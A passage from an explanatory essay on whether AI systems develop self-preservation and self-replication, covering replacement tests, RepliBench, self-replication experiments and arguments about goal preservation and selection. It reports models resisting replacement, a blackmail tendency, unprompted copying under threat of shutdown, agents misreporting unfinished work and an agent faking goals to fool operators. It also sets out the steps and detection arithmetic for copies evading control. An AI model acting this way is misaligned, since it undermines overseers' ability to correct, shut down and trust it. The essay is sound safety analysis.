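| A competitor will answer too | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new system is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
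| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
| Put the company's interests first | 48.3% | 27.4% |
| Accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

The reasoning version's baseline varied by about 15 points between runs, so only the largest drop in its column is convincing. In the other column, the model still favoured itself in almost a third of cases when directly instructed to accept replacement. When the current system was a known security risk, six models still favoured themselves in between 31% and 78% of cases.

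The instrumental argument doesn't predict this result if the model's goal is to serve the company, because the better system would serve the company better. The argument would predict the result if the model's goal were to keep its own job, but then more reasoning should help the model see that it has to stay. Instead, more reasoning reduced the bias. In another model, gpt-oss-20b, the rate fell from 70% with little reasoning to 38% with a lot. However, longer reasoning also sometimes led models to notice the test, so they may have worked out which answer the researchers wanted.

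A low self-preservation score isn't always a sign of good judgment. In a version of the test that used real models and their published test results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly every rival, including some with worse results. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its own successor, Gemini 3 Pro, 89% of the time but Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27% of the time, although Claude had the stronger results.

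### What could explain the results

Researchers have proposed several explanations for this behaviour, and each predicts a different pattern.

| Explanation | When a model should resist | What should end the resistance |
|---|---|---|
| A drive to survive | Whenever it faces shutdown or replacement | Only a stronger goal |
| Task completion | When shutdown would interrupt unfinished work | Finishing the work, or a replacement that will finish it |
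| Ambiguous instructions | When it has orders both to finish and to stop | A clear statement of which order comes first |
| Role-play | When the setting resembles a story about a threatened AI, or the prompt gives it a side to argue for | A neutral setting or role |

In the maths test, task completion and ambiguous instructions explain most of the resistance. The models had work to finish, and clear orders ended nearly all the resistance. In the replacement test, role-play is a more plausible explanation. The prompt told the model which system it was, and the model argued for that system, much as a salesperson praises whichever brand they are selling. The models that ignored the instruction to accept replacement may still have a drive to survive.

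A University of California study described by Fortune (2026) found that models also act to protect other models from shutdown. A drive for their own survival doesn't predict this behavior. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned concern for others from human data, or may have "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents".

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of dangerous AI traits. They rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability. None of the studies was highly realistic. They chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results, and covered only systems available up to mid-2025. More capable systems may plan resistance more easily, and testers may find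 it harder to detect.

### What a designer would have to do

Engineers can easily choose to build in self-preservation, and it is sometimes sensible, as when they design robot vacuum cleaners not to fall down stairs. Isaac Asimov's fictional Third Law of Robotics goes much further by requiring a robot to protect its own existence. Boudry rejects this law and argues in Human Progress that an AI should be indifferent to shutdown by authorised people. A delivery robot can avoid traffic and still let its operator turn it off.

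Self-preservation can arise as an instrumental goal without the designer intending it. The designer only has to build a system that can plan, give it a goal that shutdown would frustrate, and leave it some way to prevent the shutdown. The designer can remove the last condition by keeping the off switch out of the system's reach. The designer could also change the system's goals or preferences, but Thorstad argues that existing technical proposals for doing so make AI systems perform considerably worse.

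A model can also pick up self-preservation by imitating its training text, which requires even less from the designer. Removing the behaviour takes deliberate work. Anthropic said that its later training at first did not change Claude's tendency to blackmail, and that examples of good behaviour were not enough to fix it. Gulf News reports that the most effective methods taught the model why such behaviour is wrong.

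An AI can also last without any tendency to preserve itself. *Instrumental succession* points out that companies already protect their models from attack and termination, and buy chips and electricity for them. Omohundro expected an AI to seek much the same things for itself. The companies do this for their own reasons, and a model that never resists shutdown benefits as much as one that does.

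## Whether self-replication must be built in

An AI model can become very common without being able to copy itself, because companies copy it. A programmer can also build in self-replication, in which no person does the copying. Self-replication can also appear by accident among programs that nobody designed to copy anything, or a capable AI can work out how to copy itself because a copy would help with a task.

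### Ability, tendency and inherited differences

An AI has the ability to replicate if it can make a working copy of itself when someone tells it to. It has a tendency to replicate if it does so without being told. A coding agent that can set up servers might be able to install itself on one but never do it in years of use. Another agent might try to copy itself and fail every time.

The ability and tendency to self-replicate are not enough for evolution. The program that spread across the ARPA network had both but never improved. Evolution also requires inherited differences that affect how many copies a system leaves.

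Most self-replication tests of language models measure ability, because the researchers tell the model to copy itself. A high score shows what the model could do if it tried or if someone with bad intentions asked it to.

### Written in by a programmer

The ecologist Thomas Ray built copying into Tierra, a system of competing programs he described in 1991. According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), he wrote a self-replicating program in the assembly language of a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. This starting program, known as the ancestor, had the ability and the tendency to replicate, because running it meant copying it. He then let a colony of copies compete, with mutation creating inherited differences among them.

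Ray designed Tierra's ancestor program to replicate by itself, but selection produced parasites that couldn't replicate alone. Programs could use nearby memory, so one that had lost its copying instructions could still reproduce by running a neighbour's. Losing those instructions was even an advantage, because a shorter program takes less time to copy, but only while there were enough complete programs nearby to exploit.

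Building in replication doesn't guarantee a lasting population either. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes an older system called Coreworld, in which experimenters added a working replicator to a shared memory. The replicator failed to take over, and errors in its own copying eventually drove it extinct. Eigen's error threshold describes the same danger for molecules.

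### Replicators from random code

Tierra began with a replicator, so it couldn't show whether one would appear where none existed. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested this by filling a pool with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. Their programming language had ten instructions, and the other 246 possible byte values did nothing when run. A random program therefore contained only two or three instructions on average. The experiment repeated three steps:

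1. The computer picked two programs at random and joined them end to end.
2. It ran the pair as one program, up to a fixed number of steps. Some instructions copied bytes from one place to another, so each program could overwrite itself or its partner.
3. It cut the result in half and returned both halves to the pool.

The pool always held the same number of programs, and a program could reproduce only by overwriting its partner with a copy of itself. A program that did this reliably turned one copy into two, and each of those could then overwrite another partner. Selection followed from these rules, although the experimenters had set no goal and nothing scored the programs.

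The researchers detected takeovers by compressing the contents of the pool, since a pool full of near-identical programs compresses much better than random bytes. Replicators took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds of pairing. In one run that they traced byte by byte, the first replicator appeared at about round 2,355, and a different family of replicators later took over the pool.

They also ran three comparisons of 1,000 runs each:

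| Starting pool | Rounds | Runs in which replicators took over |
|---|---|---|
| Random programs | 16,000 | 40% |
| Random programs | 128 | 0.3% |
| Random programs and one handwritten replicator | 128 | 22% |
| Random programs, with no mutations and a fixed schedule of pairings | 16,000 | About 50% |

The replicators were rarely there from the start. If they had been, many more of the short runs would have ended in a takeover, as 22% did when the researchers added a replicator by hand. The runs without mutation show that random changes to the code weren't necessary.

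The 22% also shows how easily a new replicator can be lost. In half of its encounters, the other program comes first when the two are joined and may destroy it before it can copy itself.

Whether replicators appeared depended heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth, a single byte could copy itself to the neighbouring program, and replicators took over in almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, none appeared even after billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator the researchers could write was 60 bytes long. They changed the language to reduce this to 25 bytes, but still no replicators appeared. Handwritten replicators often took over when the researchers put them into either version of SUBLEQ, so a language can support replicators and still be very unlikely to produce the first one.

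### What the random programs already had

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mainly through programs modifying themselves and each other, rather than through random starts and mutations. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares two authors with the original paper, challenged this. The 2024 method could detect a replicator only after it had spread. The new method tests individual programs by pairing them with random bytes and checking whether they still copy themselves after five rounds.

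Knierim and colleagues used this detector to compare the interacting programs with a search that generated random ones. They counted how many programs each method examined, on average, before it found a replicator.

| Method | Programs examined |
|---|---|
| Interacting programs | 5 million |
| Random programs, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random programs, half of the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
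| The same, with one extra useful value among the instructions | 94,000 |

Interaction found a replicator faster than a completely random search did, but a random search with a better mix of bytes was more than ten times as fast as interaction. A person chose that mix, which helped the random search, but the result still shows that interaction isn't an especially good way to find a replicator.

Interaction was still necessary for replicators to spread, because even a program that can copy itself has nothing to overwrite if it never interacts with another. Knierim and colleagues also limited how programs could combine copied pieces of code. Replicators still appeared, but they no longer took over the pool.

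These experiments show that a replicator can arise without anyone writing one. But the experimenters supplied a language with copying instructions and a pool in which any program could overwrite any other. Ordinary operating systems prevent most programs from writing to each other's memory. A copy of a modern AI system would also need its billions of learned numbers and a large amount of supporting software. If 25 bytes were too many for chance to assemble in SUBLEQ, chance is very unlikely to assemble the means to copy such a system, although an AI that can plan could try to copy itself deliberately.

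### Copying as a step in a task

A copy can share the work or finish it if the original fails, so the argument for instrumental convergence applies to replication as well as survival. In the earlier example, a system doing a year-long job had a 41% chance of being shut down. If it had one copy that independently faced the same risk, the chance that both would be shut down would be about 17%. The benefit disappears if the same operator would switch off both or would start a replacement anyway.

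Whether an AI could carry out such a plan depends on several skills. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a set of tests published in 2025, covers four things that an AI would need to do:

- obtain its own weights
- obtain money or computing power
- get a copy running on new machines
- keep the copy running without people regaining control of it.

The tests cover these skills separately, in 20 groups of tasks, and simulate outside services where possible. A model that fails some of them probably can't replicate across the internet, but passing all of them wouldn't prove that it can. If a model had a 60% chance of completing each of the four stages, and the chances were independent, it would complete all four 13% of the time.

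In the first results, the best of seven models was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and in nine groups when given the hardest versions. This standard is generous, since a model that succeeds only 7% of the time would meet it, and in the real world a failed attempt might alert someone. But the scores may understate what the models could do, because some refused tasks after identifying the environment as simulated, or reported finishing work that they hadn't started.

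Scores have risen quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 groups. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. The leading models did best on simplified tasks that involved getting money and computing power, but they struggled to start a copy and keep it running. The institute thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Its report covers models released up to October 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher.

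### An experiment with the whole process

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, combined 32 language models with software that let them run commands, and gave each resulting system ten attempts to copy itself from start to finish. Eleven systems succeeded at least once. The best two succeeded in 70% of attempts, and one with a model small enough to run on a personal computer succeeded in 30%. Models with higher scores on general tests tended to do better. Some of the 21 systems that failed might have succeeded with more attempts, since a system with a 10% success rate has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row.

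All the models had openly available weights. An agent that uses a commercial model over the internet can copy its own software, but the copy still depends on the company's server, so both stop if the company switches the server off. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), an earlier paper by the same group, required a successful copy to be separate from the original for a similar reason.

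The set-up made success much easier than it would be in the outside world. Pan and colleagues told each system to replicate and gave it login details for a second environment, which was on the same physical machine but had its own data-centre processor. Each system could read its own weights, and its files included scripts for starting the model. No one tried to stop it. Replicating still took more than copying a folder, because the system had to work out the steps for itself and install some missing software.

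The success criterion was also fairly weak. The researchers counted a copy as successful if its model and agent software were running and it responded to a greeting. This doesn't show whether the copy could make another copy. One RepliBench task does check for that.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had judged the risk from their own models to be minimal, but Pan and colleagues argue that the companies failed to bring out the models' full abilities. That is plausible, because the software around a model can greatly affect what it achieves. But the companies and Pan's group tested different models on different tasks, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

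### Copying without an instruction

In a further experiment, Pan and colleagues gave systems an unrelated task in an environment that revealed a plan to shut them down. They report that systems sometimes copied themselves without being explicitly told to. Müller and colleagues cite the paper as one source for their claim that AI has copied itself unprompted. The claim fits this experiment but not the main one.

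The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, reported no evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously. Both findings could be correct, because a model that would never copy itself during ordinary work may still do so when a researcher arranges a situation in which copying is an obvious way to avoid shutdown. The experiment by Pan and colleagues is evidence of a tendency to self-replicate under threat of shutdown. Researchers would have to observe models in normal use to find out how often this tendency appears elsewhere.

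### Looking for a case outside a test

Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports that in 2026 the safety group Palisade Research found that AI models could, when instructed, make unauthorised copies of themselves on other machines in a controlled network. Jamieson O'Reilly, a cybersecurity expert who wasn't involved, said the test environment was much less well defended than a company network with even moderate monitoring. He said ordinary malware had copied itself for decades, but he knew of no case of anyone getting a locally run language model to do so outside a test.

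The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face came closer to self-replication than agents in a laboratory exercise, because they acted on systems outside OpenAI's control. But moving the software that directs an attack is different from copying the model that makes the decisions. If the model was still running on OpenAI's servers, the company could stop every agent by turning the model off.

Anthropic published further experiments on 12 October 2026. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that small models could carry out many of the steps of self-replication but struggled to complete all of them in sequence. Some stronger models completed the sequence in simplified tests with certain security steps removed. Anthropic predicted that small models could replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate,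 though they would probably spread slowly.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters that the work had "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) also quotes Jessica Ji, a Georgetown University analyst, who thought the possibility was reasonable to consider but its likelihood was still unknown. Anthropic reached its date by extending a trend, and the last step in a long process can be much harder than the earlier ones. But the prediction is unusually easy to check, because the date is less than three months after the announcement.

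### From one copy to a population

A copy that works for an hour in a test falls far short of a population that sustains itself. Each copy needs a machine to run on, which makes model size a problem. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 14 billion parameters takes up about 28 gigabytes, and one with 123 billion takes up about 246. O'Reilly expects defenders to notice if an AI transfers 100 gigabytes each time it enters a new machine. Smaller models are easier to move and run, but they are worse at the task. This trade-off should weaken as small models improve.

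Money is another constraint. If a suitable processor rents for $2 an hour, one copy costs about $1,440 a month, and a thousand copies cost about $1.4 million. A copy that can't earn its rent stops running when its account runs out of money. In the first RepliBench results, models could persuade simulated people to give them money, but they failed every identity check of the kind banks use. Stealing computing power would avoid the rent but give the machine's owner a reason to look for the intruder.

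Detection matters because a population grows only if each copy makes, on average, more than one further copy before someone removes it. Suppose each copy has time for five attempts. If 10% of attempts succeed, each copy makes an average of 0.5 further copies, and a population of 1,000 falls below one after ten generations. If 25% succeed, the average is 1.25, and the population grows to about 9,300 in the same number of generations. A modest improvement in ability could therefore turn failed outbreaks into a growing one. Better detection can reverse the change, since halving the number of attempts at the 25% success rate would lower the average to about 0.6.

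A population can grow without evolving if error checking keeps every copy identical, like the locked copies in Harris's model. A hundred thousand such copies might do enormous damage, but later copies would be no better at hiding than the first, and defenders could use a weakness found in one against all of them.

Copies with identical weights could still inherit differences through other parts of the system. Suppose each copy keeps notes on which methods avoided detection and passes them to its successors. Copies with better notes would leave more descendants, and the ecosystem scenario would then have begun.

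Good notes could even save a population that was dying out, much as hiding well saved one type of feral program from the clean-up in the earlier example.

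## Whether a self-improving AI could keep selection out

Unlike a species, an AI might notice that selection is changing it. If it found that copies of itself that skip their safety checks multiply faster than copies that run them, it could repair the altered copies, stop making new ones, or refuse to build any successor that skips the checks. This would work only if the AI wanted to keep its present goals and could tell whether a successor shares them. It would also need some way to deal with rivals that it didn't build and can't repair.

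### Judging a new goal by the old one

An AI that wants to win chess games will probably win fewer of them if it starts wanting something else, so its current goal gives it a reason to keep that goal. For this reason, Omohundro listed goal preservation among his "drives", alongside self-preservation. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) formalized this argument by proving that an agent never changes its goals if it modifies itself only when the change scores strictly higher by its current goals.

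*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) found that the argument works for only one of three kinds of agent. In the paper's model, an agent chooses at each step what to do in the world and which goal or decision-making rule it will have next. A hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the goal it will have then. An ignorant agent scores the future by its present goal but assumes it will keep making decisions as it does now, even if it modifies itself. A realistic agent also uses its present goal, but accounts for the fact that its modified version will make the later decisions.

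Their example is an AI that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug. Typing a certain command would replace its goal with one that every outcome satisfies completely. Suppose the AI has 100 games left to play. It would win 60 of them with its present goal but only five with the new one, which would give it no reason to play well.

| Agent | Value it puts on keeping the goal | Value it puts on changing the goal | Choice |
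|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 60 | 100 | Change |
| Ignorant | 60 | 60 | Either |
| Realistic | 60 | 5 | Keep |

The hedonistic agent expects 100 because its future self will be fully satisfied with every game. The ignorant agent expects to win 60 games either way, so it might change its goal by accident. Only the realistic agent sees that it would win 55 fewer games if it made the change.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out making the best possible choices, every later version of it will also make the best possible choices, as judged by the original goal. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. Hibbard's agent had to refuse any change that brought no improvement, but this result holds even if the agent chooses at random between equally good options.

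The hedonistic agent is the most worrying of the three. Once it has given itself a goal that is always satisfied, it may care only about staying switched on to enjoy it. This would be another way for a survival drive to appear without selection or a designer who wanted one. But the agent might equally not mind being switched off, and Everitt and colleagues leave open which outcome to expect. They warn that reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding it, can create hedonistic incentives. Current language models don't rank their options by an explicit formula, so it is unclear which of the three agents they most resemble.

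Even a realistic agent can cause problems by preserving its goal. If the designers made a mistake in the goal, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant it to learn its goal gradually from people, it may prefer to stop learning. The proof also doesn't rule out that the chess AI could keep its goal but tamper with the chess program so that the program reports wins that never happened.

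The proof also assumes that nothing outside the agent reacts to a change in its goal, and selection is such a reaction. Suppose the chess AI's operators will keep it running only if it also cares about entertaining its opponents. It would win six of ten games with its old goal before they switched it off, but 50 of all 100 games with a mixed goal. A realistic agent would then change its goal, because 50 wins are better than six by the goal it already has. In such a case, foresight leads the AI to make the change selection would have made, only sooner. If the operators couldn't tell which goal it had, it would do better still to keep the old one and just act entertaining.

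### Trusting a successor

A realistic agent in this model knows exactly what each change to itself will do, but a real AI would have to find out. That may be easy for a change to a few lines of code. It is harder for a successor with a new design, because that successor will build successors of its own, and the AI needs some reason to trust all of them.

*Tiling Agents*, a short entry on the forum LessWrong, explains the name for this problem. Each agent builds a similar or slightly better agent, so the design repeats like a pattern of tiles. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied such agents in a setting where they act only on what they can prove, as the Gödel machine does.

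Suppose a parent AI takes an action only after proving that it is safe, and wants to build a child that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The parent can't check all of the child's actions in advance, because the child will meet situations that the parent never considered. It needs a general proof that whatever the child proves safe is safe. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, rules this out. A consistent formal system that includes arithmetic can prove "if I can prove this statement, then it is true" only for statements that it can already prove. The parent therefore can't prove in general that reasoning as strong as its own is reliable.

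An agent that approves successors by formal proof can trust only those that reason from weaker axioms than its own, and each successor faces the same limit. If the first agent's axioms could be weakened ten times, it could start a line of ten generations. The last generation could not approve any successor that did its own proving, even though each generation was supposed to be an improvement. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid it in some cases, but they left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide which changes to approve.

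An AI could reduce the problem by never changing part of itself. A reader of *Seeking Collaborators*, a later call for research on tiling agents, suggested studying systems in which the top level of the learning process stays fixed while everything below it can become very powerful. It might be easier to show that such a system keeps its goals. But it can't improve the fixed part, so a rival that rewrites all of itself might overtake it.

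The obstacle arises from the demand for proof, and existing self-improving programs use tests instead. But tests leave some risk with each redesign, and the risks add up. If each redesign has a one in 1,000 chance of losing the goal, the chance that the goal survives 10,000 redesigns is about one in 22,000. Raising that chance to 99% would require a risk of about one in a million per redesign. Checking copies for errors doesn't lower this risk, because it comes from redesigns wrongly judged to be improvements.

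A careful AI could make fewer changes to itself or spend longer checking each one. It could take a century over a single redesign if it had no rivals, but any less careful rivals would have time to get ahead.

### Rivals and the singleton

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom described how a civilisation could keep growing more complex and intelligent while losing everything people value about it. Suppose some digital minds spend a tenth of their time on music, friendship and play, while others only work. If these activities do nothing to get a mind copied, the workers will come to outnumber the rest, even if no individual ever changes its goals. Minds might also hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs, until the economy ran without any conscious beings in it.

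The music lovers could foresee all this but not prevent it, because their share of the population would shrink unless they gave up the music they were trying to save. Bostrom concluded that under certain conditions the only remedy is a globally coordinated policy that changes which kinds of mind are fittest. Such a policy needs a singleton, because any group outside its reach could ignore the rules and outgrow everyone who obeyed them. Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world government and a shared moral code that can enforce itself, so it need not be a dictator or a single machine.

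For instance, suppose the tireless minds double each year, while an equal number of music lovers multiply by 1.8. A singleton could act like a breeder by taking 5% of the tireless minds' output and giving it to the music lovers, so that both groups multiplied by 1.9. Loving music would no longer be a handicap, though selection would still act on every other trait.

The economist Robin Hanson expects competition to continue. In *Earth: A Status Report*, he accepts that evolution will go on changing his descendants, "including as needed their values". He and Bostrom seem to mostly agree about what selection does when nobody controls it, but they disagree about whether to object to it. People who see very different descendants as their heirs have less reason to want a singleton than people who see them as replacements. An AI that judges its successors by its present goals would probably side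 with Bostrom, because it would consider a successor with different goals a failure.

In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (Carlsmith, 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says that the best futures would probably require a good deal of control over competition. This might include a ban on creating certain kinds of agent, or limits on reproduction and on settling space. The prospect frightens him because whoever could enforce such rules could also impose a tyranny or halt learning and discovery. He is also unsure that such control is possible, since a singleton would have to foresee conflicts among its own parts and prevent its own values from drifting, while still leaving room for growth.

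### Selection among the parts

Remmelt Ellen, who sets out an argument by Forrest Landry, believes that no system could control its own parts well enough to keep selection out. Ellen's essay *The convergent dynamic we missed* considers an AI that maintains itself without people. The AI's hardware wears out, so it must run the mines, chemical plants and chip factories needed to make replacements. It is therefore a changing population of parts, even if it acts as a single agent.

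Some parts of the system will happen to affect their surroundings in ways that help keep them running or get more of them made. For example, maintenance software that orders slightly too many of the processors it runs on will end up with more running copies than software that orders the right number, although no one designed it to spread. Ellen argues that, over time, the whole system drifts towards producing the conditions its parts need, which differ from the ones people need. Making chips involves temperatures above 1,400°C, and computers run best in extreme cold, whereas people need to be close to room temperature throughout their lives.

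Landry and Ellen call this substrate-needs convergence, where the substrate is the material a system is made of. Landry estimates that it would wipe out life across the Earth's ecosystems in less than 500 years. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a series of posts on the theory, applies it to fully self-sufficient machine ecosystems and concludes that the only safe course is not to build one.

Ellen argues that even if the AI tried to correct the drift, it would remove only the harmful variants it could detect, leaving the others to spread. This happened on a small scale to Ofria, whose test for fast copying favoured programs that copied slowly only during the test.

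One of Ellen's readers gave a stronger reply, that a large population of copies could keep checking one another's entire software and switch off any copy that had changed. If three checkers each miss a fault 1% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three miss it only once in a million. But identical checkers may all miss the same faults, which would leave the chance at 1%. Ellen objects that tracing the side effects of an entire industry is not a simple task like comparing software.

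The reader also pointed out that an AI that understood the argument could act on it. It could put its factories on uninhabited planets or change the material it is made of. If nothing else worked, an AI that cared about people could shut itself down. Ellen objects that this assumes the AI's concern for people has survived the process.

The argument identifies a real pressure but doesn't show that it must overcome the AI's control. No control system can track every effect of every part, but it may be enough to track the effects that accumulate. Parts also evolve only if their replacements inherit their differences. When a factory makes all its chips from one approved design, a chip that happens to help its own kind doesn't pass that difference on. The over-ordering software is a better candidate because new machines receive copies of it, but the controller could still compare orders with needs.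 Ellen supports the 500-year figure with reasons to expect fast evolution, such as how quickly factories produce new hardware, but these don't establish how strong selection would be or how well a controller could resist it.

### Copying the reproducer's strategy

A singleton may be unnecessary if an AI with other goals can compete on equal terms. Suppose one AI wants only to make more of itself, and another wants to collect stamps. The stamp collector can see that it will end up with the most stamps by putting everything into growth now and buying stamps later. Until it starts buying them, it acts exactly like the pure reproducer and grows just as fast.

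The AI researcher Paul Christiano discussed this idea in 2019 as the strategy-stealing assumption, a term borrowed from the mathematics of games. If people control 99% of the world's resources and a hostile AI controls 1%, people could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and copy the AI's strategy. Each group should then do at least as well as the AI on average, so people should keep about 99% of the resources.

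The saving comes from waiting. Suppose the two AI systems each start with one computer, and whatever they reinvest doubles in each generation. After 30 generations, a pure reproducer has about a billion computers.

| Share of resources the stamp collector spends on stamps in each generation | Its share of all computers after 30 generations |
|---|---|
| Nothing until the end | 50% |
| 0.1% | 49% |
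| 1% | 43% |
| 10% | 4% |

An agent that puts off pursuing what it values loses no growth, and one that uses a tenth of a percent of its resources on it along the way loses very little. Regularly using 10% is ruinous because the loss compounds, which is why Bostrom's music lovers decline. If they cared only about the total amount of music in the long run, they could stop playing for 30 generations, but people who want music in their own lives can't wait that long.

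Putting off stamp collecting makes sense only if the stamp collector can eventually start. Once the two systems have claimed all the computers, it can start if its holdings take few resources to defend. If using 5% of its resources on defence is enough to make an attack not worthwhile, it has 95% left for stamps. But if an attacker can seize anything that an equal force isn't guarding, the stamp collector has to match the resources the reproducer puts into its military for as long as the reproducer exists, and can never switch to collecting stamps.

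Carlsmith distinguishes this problem from an ordinary arms race, in which every side would rather devote fewer resources to competing and so has a reason to make a deal. He is fairly optimistic that advanced technology will make such deals easier. But no such deal is possible with what he calls locusts, agents that want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible for its own sake, because they have no desire to race less.

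Locusts might also be faster. Carlsmith imagines one that burns most of a galaxy to reach the next galaxy 1% sooner, which an agent with any use for the galaxy would hesitate to do. How much that 1% matters depends on whether the competitors are heading for the same stars. Suppose a locust and a system 1% slower start together on a line of evenly spaced stars, and whichever reaches a star first can hold it. If they go in opposite directions, the slower one still gets 99 stars for every 100 the locust gets. If they go in the same direction, the locust reaches every star first and the slower one gets none.

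One reader of Carlsmith's talk estimated a roughly 80% chance that defenders will have the advantage in space, because attackers have so far to travel. On that view, leaving locusts completely unrestrained would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. The reader acknowledged that the most efficient large structures might be easy targets. Carlsmith says people often tell him they are confident about defence in space, which he finds surprising. Nobody has experience of such a war, so the 80% is at best an informed guess.

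The stamp collector is also an unusually convenient example, because collecting stamps can be postponed and doesn't restrict how the AI competes. An AI whose goal is to run a hospital can't let its patients die for 30 generations while it builds up resources. One that has to protect people has a weakness its rivals don't have. An AI that refuses to lie or steal has fewer strategies to choose from, and if the fastest way to grow involved making other beings suffer, an AI that cared about them couldn't use it without defeating its own purpose. The assumption is therefore most plausible for goals that are about the distant future and allow any means, whereas many human values concern the nearer term and rule out some means.

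Patience also makes a goal harder to keep. Carlsmith notes that agents that don't mind if their values drift don't have to use resources to prevent it. A pure reproducer has an even greater advantage, because selection removes descendants that lose the urge to reproduce. A postponed goal doesn't affect an AI's behaviour, so selection neither removes nor maintains it. If each generation had a 99.9% chance of passing on the wish to collect stamps, and no line that lost the wish ever regained it, only about 37% of the lines would still have it after 1,000 generations. Observers couldn't tell which ones, because a patient stamp collector behaves exactly like a pure reproducer until it starts collecting stamps.
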